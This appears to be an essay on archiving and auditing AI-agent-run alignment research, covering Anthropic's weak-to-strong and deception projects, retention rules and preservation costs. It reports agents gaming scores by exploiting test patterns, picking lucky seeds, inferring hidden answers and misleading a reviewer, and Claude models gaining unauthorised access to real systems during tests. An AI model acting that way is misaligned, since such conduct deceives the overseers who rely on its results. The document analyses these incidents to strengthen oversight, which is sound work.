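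The safeguards have gaps. An outsider can check a mini-paper against its frozen identifier only if the identifier is public and the text is unchanged. The two mini-papers in the appendix, one by an agent and one by a person, were "lightly edited for formatting", so if the identifier is a hash, the printed text won't match it. The monitor also let through some omissions. The agent's mini-paper for deception gives the learning rate, batch size and random seed, but for the number of examples of each type it refers to "fixed constants given in the submission", meaning the code.

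### Why the final code is not enough

Agents in both projects tried to raise their scores without finding better methods. In April, some exploited patterns in the test data. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Another, asked to judge whether programs were correct, ran them against tests of its own. Other agents tried many random seeds and used the best-scoring model to train the next one. Others worked out some of the hidden answers from changes in the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the scores.

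The final code would expose the first two tricks, because a script that picks the most common answer has to contain the instruction to do so. It would not expose the selection of seeds, because a script with seed 17 looks the same whether 17 was the first seed the agent tried or the hundredth. Re-running the script could even mislead an auditor, since it may well reproduce the high score and appear to confirm the result. A few answers worked out from the server's scores would also look like ordinary predictions in the final file. An auditor would have to see every submission, with its score and time, to notice that many of them differed by a single answer.

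After each run in August, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the agents' traces, including their reasoning. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. The code in such a case is a method that the monitor had already approved, so the cheating is visible only in the repeated submissions and the reasoning. Ten agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer, with some doing more than one of these. Only one of the 39 entries reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method.

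The true rate may be higher than 2.4%, since nobody knows how much cheating the monitor missed. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. A better monitor in 2031 could test this, but only if the traces survive. The method counts in the August paper's chart of the ten failures add up to 1,660, which is 59 more than the monitor covered. Researchers could also use the traces to check whether the monitor skipped those 59 or the two totals count different things.

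### An inventory for 2031

Suppose an outside auditor in 2031 wants to check one headline claim from each project. The April claim is that the agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap on chat replies. The August claim is that their best method closed 82% of the deception gap in Gemma-2-2B.

The April code is on GitHub. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research* and *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research* (2026) are machine-written summaries of its instructions and may contain mistakes. According to them, the repository includes the three datasets, the code for five baseline methods, saved baseline results, a lock file and the means to build a Docker image. Neither lists the agents' logs or the code for their winning methods. According to both, the simplest way to run the agents locally can expose the correct answers to them, so an auditor who used it could get an inflated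 score.

The August repository is in the personal GitHub account of the first author, who did the work on a fellowship. A footnote in the paper describes the repository's contents as "Code and benchmarks", and Anthropic says the repository includes the software that ran the agents. Both papers link to a repository's front page rather than to a particular commit.

| Ingredient | April claim | August claim | Main risk by 2031 |
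|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Hosted: Claude Opus 4.6 | Hosted: Claude Opus 4.8 | Retirement, probably within a year or two |
| Models they trained | Public: two Qwen models | Public: Gemma-2-2B | Small, if somebody keeps a copy |
| Data and scoring | Public, on GitHub | Public benchmarks, but the scores came from a private subset | The owner deletes or changes the repository |
| Software environment | A lock file and a Docker recipe | Whatever the released code specifies | Old packages may not run on new processors |
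| Winning method | Not identified in the report | Mini-paper in the appendix, with some constants only in the code | An incomplete description |
| Trained weights | Not mentioned in the release | Not mentioned in the release | Anthropic deletes them |
| Logs and code snapshots | In Anthropic's storage | In Anthropic's storage | Anthropic deletes them |

The hosted models will become unavailable first. This does little harm to these two claims, because training Gemma with a method that Opus 4.8 invented doesn't require Opus 4.8. The software environment will probably stop working next. The April code relies on PyTorch, Unsloth and vLLM, which are libraries for training and running models on graphics processors. The lock file records their versions, but that doesn't ensure those versions will work with a processor from 2031.

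A bigger obstacle to checking the April claim already exists, because Wen and colleagues don't say which method scored 0.97. The five methods they describe scored 0.93, 0.78, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.62. They say only that their best method was one of the two they tried on mathematics and coding. Unless its code is somewhere in the repository, a reader in 2026 is no better placed to check the claim than the auditor will be in 2031.

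This omission also makes it harder to tell which method was tested on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's announcement says the trial used the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report says it used the one that scored 0.78. If the technical report is right, the best method has never been tested at production scale, and the disappointing result is little evidence about it. The trial's records would quickly show which method was used.

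### Which claims could still be checked

| Claim | Best check for an outsider in 2031 |
|---|---|
| The best method that people tuned in April scored 0.23 | Re-execution, if the repository and its packages survive |
| One of the agents' methods scored 0.93 | Reimplementation from an outline of the code |
| The agents' best method scored 0.97 | Anthropic's records only |
| The April method made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's records only |
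| The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap | Re-execution if its code is in the repository, otherwise reimplementation from the mini-paper |
| That method lowered the Petri score from 7.5 to 5.65 | Rereading the conversations, if Anthropic releases them, or a new audit with another judge |
| The agents beat the human ideas for deception | Reimplementation of the best human idea, which is also in the appendix |
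| Agents cheated in 2.4% of cases | Anthropic's records only |
| Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in an early Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's records only |

A reimplementation would leave much doubt about the exact scores. For the method that scored 0.93, the outline gives the number of seeds (16) and the share of extreme predictions to discard, but not the learning rate or how long the main search should run. If a new version reached only 0.6, the auditor couldn't tell whether the missing settings explained the gap or the original score was wrong. The mini-paper for deception is much more detailed, but it does not specify how many examples of each type to use.

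Publishing the trained model would remove most of this doubt for the August claim. The agent changed Gemma only through an adapter, a small set of extra numbers added to part of the model. The adapter would take up less than ten megabytes if saved separately before the agent merged it into the model. Years after the run, an auditor could combine it with the public Gemma weights, score the result on the same benchmarks, and test instruction-following on more than the original 200 prompts. This could turn the weak check for lost abilities into a strong one.

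An auditor could also use the released software to start a new search with the agents available in 2031. This would be a new experiment, and success would show only that the later agents can find a good method. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because the August searches varied a lot from run to run. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed parts of the system to see which mattered, the results for sycophancy ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%, but repeating the same set-up could shift the score by more than the gaps between set-ups. Some searches also take too much computing time to repeat. In two larger runs, 12 agents with eight H100 processors each worked for a week, or about 16,000 processor-hours per run.

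Only Anthropic's records can support the claims about both tests on its own Claude models, which are the closest evidence on whether these methods would help to align the systems people use. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests even with well-kept containers and links, because the models and the production training system were never public. Anthropic could repeat the Sonnet 4 trial if it kept the training system as well as the weights. It is less certain to be able to repeat the Opus 4.8 experiment, which used an early checkpoint that its promise to preserve weights may not cover. If Anthropic deletes that checkpoint, no one will be able to repeat the experiment, and the saved audit conversations will be the only way to check the 65%.

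## Setting an archival standard

Anthropic may keep the records behind those claims for decades, but no major archival standard or AI law clearly requires it to. Existing rules mostly cover related matters, such as how an archive should operate, how to describe software, or how long a company must keep a product's paperwork. A standard for AI-run research can still borrow many of its parts from these rules.

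### What existing standards ask for

Many digital archives follow the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a reference model that space agencies developed and ISO publishes as ISO 14721, most recently in 2025. OAIS requires an archive to obtain enough control over the files to preserve them, and to keep whatever its expected readers need to understand the files without asking the people who made them. For the Gemma run, that would include a note on the format of the saved answers and on what evaluate.py counts as a pass. But OAIS doesn't specify which files researchers must hand over, so an archive could follow it fully and hold only the Gemma paper and train.py.

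Under the FAIR Principles for Research Software (2022), software should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Every version should have its own identifier, a licence, an account of its origin and references to the other software it needs. None of the principles requires the software to run, and under one of them the description should stay available even after the software is gone.

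RO-Crate is a format for packaging research files along with descriptions of the files and how they relate. An extension for recording runs covers a program's inputs, outputs, start and finish times, and whether it failed, so the Gemma team could use it to describe the training run that timed out as well as the one it reported. However, a crate can link to a file instead of including it, and the description stays valid after the link breaks. In RO-Crate's vocabulary, the "agent" behind an action should also be a person or an organisation, so the team would have to list Opus 4.5 as software and decide for itself how to record the prompts and model settings.

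A framework for describing later checks has the same gap. *PRIMAD-LID* (Aloqalaa, Soiland-Reyes and Goble, 2026) extends a 2016 model that divides a computational study into platform, research objective, implementation, method, actor and data. A checker states which of these changed. Running evaluate.py on a newer graphics processor changes only the platform, while rewriting train.py from the paper's description changes the implementation. The framework defines actors as the people who contribute to a study, so it is unclear which part changes if an auditor replaces Opus 4.5 with a newer model.

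"LID" stands for lifespan, interpretation and depth, which Aloqalaa and colleagues apply to every component. Lifespan is the most useful addition for an archive. They recommend recording when somebody created, changed, last opened and last reviewed each item, and they distinguish an item's age from whether it still serves its purpose. For example, astronomers still use a file format from 1981, but Google Code has closed. The framework includes no rule for how long to keep an item or how often to test it.

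Some journals go further and run the code. The American Economic Association has a data editor whose team checks authors' files before publication. The Data and Code Availability Standard (2022), endorsed by a group of social science journals, calls for the raw data, the programs that clean and analyse it, and instructions that list the software and hardware needed. If authors can't publish their data, the association asks them to preserve it for at least five years. These rules cover only the code behind the published tables, so an agent could run twenty experiments, submit clean code for the one that happened to give the best result, and still comply fully.

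### How long the law requires

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation | Technical documentation for a high-risk AI system | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, logs | Automatic logs from a high-risk system | Six months |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for laboratory safety studies | Study plans, raw data and reports | Two or five years, depending on what happens to the study |
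| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | The full text of safety documents that a developer publishes with redactions | Five years |
| German Research Foundation's code of conduct | Research data behind publications | Usually ten years |

The EU's ten-year period applies to product documentation. The act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a system goes on the market, so the Gemma run and both of Anthropic's projects would probably fall outside it. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

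Keeping research logs for only six months would be too short. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic reported three of them in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. A six-month limit would already have deleted that transcript.

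*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest risk assessment, mentions that Anthropic was also late to discover a gap in one of its safety classifiers that had lasted eleven months.

The FDA's rules are a better model, although they apply to laboratory studies of drugs and other regulated products. They address a similar problem, since a company tests the safety of its own product and an inspector may want to check the work later. The rules define raw data as the original records needed to reconstruct and evaluate the study's report. A laboratory must name a person responsible for the archive and, if it goes out of business, transfer the records to the company that commissioned the study. An AI developer usually both commissions and conducts its own studies, so an equivalent rule would have to name an outside recipient.

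The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to what an AI auditor needs. It would have required developers to keep safety test results while a model was in use and for five years afterward, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. In December 2025 the governor and legislators agreed to rewrite much of the act to resemble California's law.

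### How much would survive ten years

The decay rates for Android apps, Dockerfiles and data links give a rough idea of what would be left if a team deposited its files and nobody touched them for ten years.

Nanni and colleagues could still rebuild and match about 79% of the apps (0.837 × 0.94). The versions ranged from new to more than seven years old, so this isn't a ten-year figure. A better starting point for estimating one is their finding that going back five years halves the number of testable apps.

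If a share *s* survives for *T* years and the rate of loss never changes, the share left after *t* years is *s*^(*t*/*T*).

| What might fail | Starting figure | Calculation | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding and matching an Android app | 50% after five years | 0.5² | 25% |
| Building from a Dockerfile | 72.4% after at most two years | 0.724⁵ | 20% |
| Opening a data link | 2.6% lost each year | 0.974¹⁰ | 77% |

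The ten-year figure for Dockerfiles is slightly too high, because the researchers rebuilt them after less than two years. If the gap was 20 months, the figure falls to 14%. The estimate for data links is also imprecise. Briney's confidence interval for the yearly loss is 0.2% to 5.0%, so between 60% and 98% of links would still work after ten years.

A constant rate of loss is a poor assumption if some projects are much sturdier than others. If half of all Dockerfiles had a 50% chance of surviving any two-year period and the other half had a 94.8% chance, 72.4% overall would still build after two years, the same share that the simple calculation assumes. After ten years, however, about 40% would still build, twice as many as that calculation predicts, because most of the fragile ones would have failed early. Losses can also speed up, for example if a major package server closes in year eight.

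The other assumption is that parts fail independently. If they do, an experiment that needs both its Dockerfile and one data link has a 15% chance of surviving (0.20 × 0.77). If the link only broke in projects whose Dockerfile had also failed, the chance would be 20%. The difference grows with the number of parts. Ten data links that fail independently have a 7% chance of all surviving, but if they all lead to the same repository and fail only when it closes, the chance is still 77%. Real projects probably lie between these cases, because one neglectful owner or one closed server can remove several parts at once.

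These estimates assume that nobody intervenes, and regular testing could change them a lot. If the failure rate is constant, a Dockerfile has about a 15% chance of failing each year. If somebody tested every Dockerfile yearly and repaired failures at Shulepov's rate of 11 in 18, about 6% would be lost for good each year and 55% would still work after ten years. Yearly testing may allow a higher repair rate, since a fault less than a year old should be easier to trace than one that has built up for years.

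A second copy also helps. If each of two copies has a 23% chance of disappearing within ten years, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is about 5%. Two copies held by the same company offer much less protection.

### Three levels of stakes

A claim that helps to justify the release of a new model should be tested at least once a year, though testing every experiment by an AI agent that often would be wasteful. The table sets out one possible standard. Its periods are judgements based on the rules and failure rates above, and nobody has tested the scheme as a whole.

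| Use of the claim | What to keep | How long | How often to re-test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else relies on it | Code, lock file, saved answers, scoring program, logs and results of every run | Five years after publication | Once, before publication | The scoring program gives the reported numbers from the saved answers |
| Other research builds on it | Also the data, trained weights, container image, build recipe and full trace | Ten years after the last known use | Yearly | The stored model, run offline, scores within a tolerance that the team set in advance |
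| It supports a decision to train, release or trust an AI system | Also the records of monitoring and of the decision, with a copy outside the developer's control | Ten years after the last system that depends on it is retired | Scoring twice a year, and a full rerun of a random sample every two years | An outside tester gets within the tolerance and can trace the decision to its evidence |

The Gemma run would start at the lowest level and move up if another team trained a model on its exercises. A method from Anthropic's August project would reach the highest level if the company used it to train a Claude model for release.

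A claim can move to a higher archival level only if the extra files that level requires still exist when somebody notices that the claim matters. A team should therefore keep everything for about the first two years, then, for claims still at the lowest level, delete what that level doesn't require. For the upper levels, the retention period should start when people stop using the claim, because a ten-year period that starts at publication could end while a model that depends on the result is still in service.

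The tester should record whether the artifact passed unaided, passed after a logged repair, failed, or could not be tested. It also helps to report coverage, Aloqalaa and colleagues' term for the share of the original results that somebody can still reproduce. A single pass or fail would not show that, say, six of a paper's ten claims can still be checked.

Every round of tests should include a control, a file that is certain to pass if the checker works. Nanni and colleagues found that F-Droid had re-tested 4,878 old app versions on a single day in 2021, and that none from before 2018 still matched. They suspect this was partly because F-Droid had updated its checking tool, which may have wrongly failed older apps. A control from the same period would have shown whether the apps or the checker had changed.

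### What it costs for one project

Suppose the Gemma run reaches the middle level. The trained and original weights take up about 16 gigabytes, and allowing another 24 for the container image, package copies, data and logs brings the total to 40. The storage prices below are Amazon's long-standing list prices for its Virginia region, at 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month for ordinary storage and about 0.1 cents for a "deep archive" from which files take hours to retrieve. The other prices are round assumptions of $3 for an H100 hour and $75 for an hour of a person's time.

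| Item | Quantity over ten years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main copy, in ordinary storage | 40 GB | $110 |
| Second copy, in a deep archive | 40 GB | $5 |
| Yearly scoring test | 10 hours on an H100 | $30 |
| One full rerun of the training | 10 hours on an H100 | $30 |
| Somebody to run the tests and read the results | 20 hours | $1,500 |
| Total | | $1,675 |

A careful team would store the second copy with a different company, at a similar price. Zenodo would hold one copy for free, since it normally accepts up to 50 gigabytes per record. Labor makes up about nine tenths of the total cost, and the estimate of 20 hours may be too low. In a test of 100 ICSE artifacts, the first attempt at running each one took five hours on average. An AI agent could do the routine tests for much less, though somebody would still have to investigate the failures.

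Choosing the right files matters more than finding cheap storage. If each of the August project's 1,601 methods produced a complete model the size of Gemma-2-2B, the weights would take up about 8.3 terabytes and cost $2,300 a year to store at Amazon's ordinary rate. If each method's weights were saved as a separate ten-megabyte adapter instead, they would fit into 16 gigabytes and cost less than $5 a year.

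The cost of a full rerun varies even more. At the assumed price, retraining all the methods would cost about $2,400, while repeating one of the project's two 16,000-hour searches would cost $48,000, not including the cost of the agents. For searches of that size, it makes more sense to rerun the best few methods than the whole search.

### The case against keeping everything

A large developer can afford to store its transcripts. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic eventually searched averaged a megabyte each, a deep archive could hold them for about $6,000 a year. Reading them is harder. A simple program first picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those.

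Keeping only a random sample would cut both costs and still reveal common problems. At the 2.4% rate of confirmed cheating in Anthropic's August project, an auditor who read 120 random traces would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. But a small sample would probably miss rare events. If each of the four break-ins appeared in only one transcript, a random 1% of the archive would have had only a 4% chance of including any of them. A better policy is to keep everything for a year or two, then only the transcripts that a monitor has flagged and a random sample of the rest. The random sample lets a later auditor estimate what the monitor missed.

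Privacy is a stronger objection, because a trace contains whatever the agent read, which may include private messages or personal details from web pages. European data protection law generally forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. It allows longer storage for research and archiving with safeguards, but a team can't easily provide them if it archives everything without knowing what the traces contain.

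Some records are dangerous to publish. The transcripts of the four break-ins could show readers how to attack real systems, and an alignment project may produce hundreds of prompts that make a model misbehave. Publication can also spoil a test, because future models may learn the answers from their training data. According to the blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, some details were withheld from the public to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

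A team can archive sensitive files without publishing them by making a sealed deposit. It encrypts the files and gives them to an outside institution, then publishes a list of the contents, their hashes, the reason for sealing them and a date for opening them. A hash can reveal a short secret. If a sealed file held only a test score, anyone could hash every possible score until one matched, so the team should add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

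Encryption adds another way to lose the files, because nobody can read them without the key. The team can split the key among three organisations so that any two can open the deposit together. The key then survives if one organisation closes, and no single employee can leak it.

An outside custodian protects files from the developer's decisions and accidents. F-Droid is a small example. In the study by Nanni and colleagues, the developers' published copies of 143 rebuilt app versions were no longer available for comparison. F-Droid had kept its own copies, and 90% of the rebuilt apps matched them.

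But custodians also attract attackers. METR (2026) describes two attacks on its systems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both attacks as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An institution that held sealed evidence from several AI developers would attract more capable attackers. It could store the encrypted files offline and require auditors to visit in person, which is slow but suits records that people rarely open.

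### When the evidence exists but outsiders can't see it

Good storage doesn't help an outsider who has no access. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from its models. Two months later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

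Examples missing from the public version of the report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. The report was only about two months old, and no links or software had stopped working.

The reviewers worked only from the internal report, which is less access than an auditor would want. Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped its publication, but did neither. In a later project, METR saw much more but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It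 said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That evidence would not have settled the matter by itself. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. They also partly disagreed on a related question: METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can read both opinions but can't fully weigh them without the missing evidence.

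In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this is a serious problem in a field without settled methods. Readers may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its scientific judgement. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can reach their own conclusions and see which evaluators do careful work. Companies would also find it harder to get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. A METR report that Cotra worked on, about a break-in at Hugging Face, explained its methods but left out the prompts and code used in the analysis.

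Evaluators can at least tell readers how much the missing material matters. METR (2026) reviewed a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, saw the unredacted text, and judged the redactions against four criteria. For its later assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing. A standard could require such a statement for every claim at the highest level, with a sealed copy of the missing evidence.

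The seal should have an end date, because some reasons for secrecy expire. A technique that would help competitors in 2026 may be common knowledge by 2029, but personal data or a working attack may need protection for longer. Each item should be opened on its date unless the developer persuades an outside body to extend the seal. Without a separate deposit, the evidence may not last until the seal ends. If California's five-year rule covers the August report, Anthropic could lawfully delete the unredacted text in August 2031.
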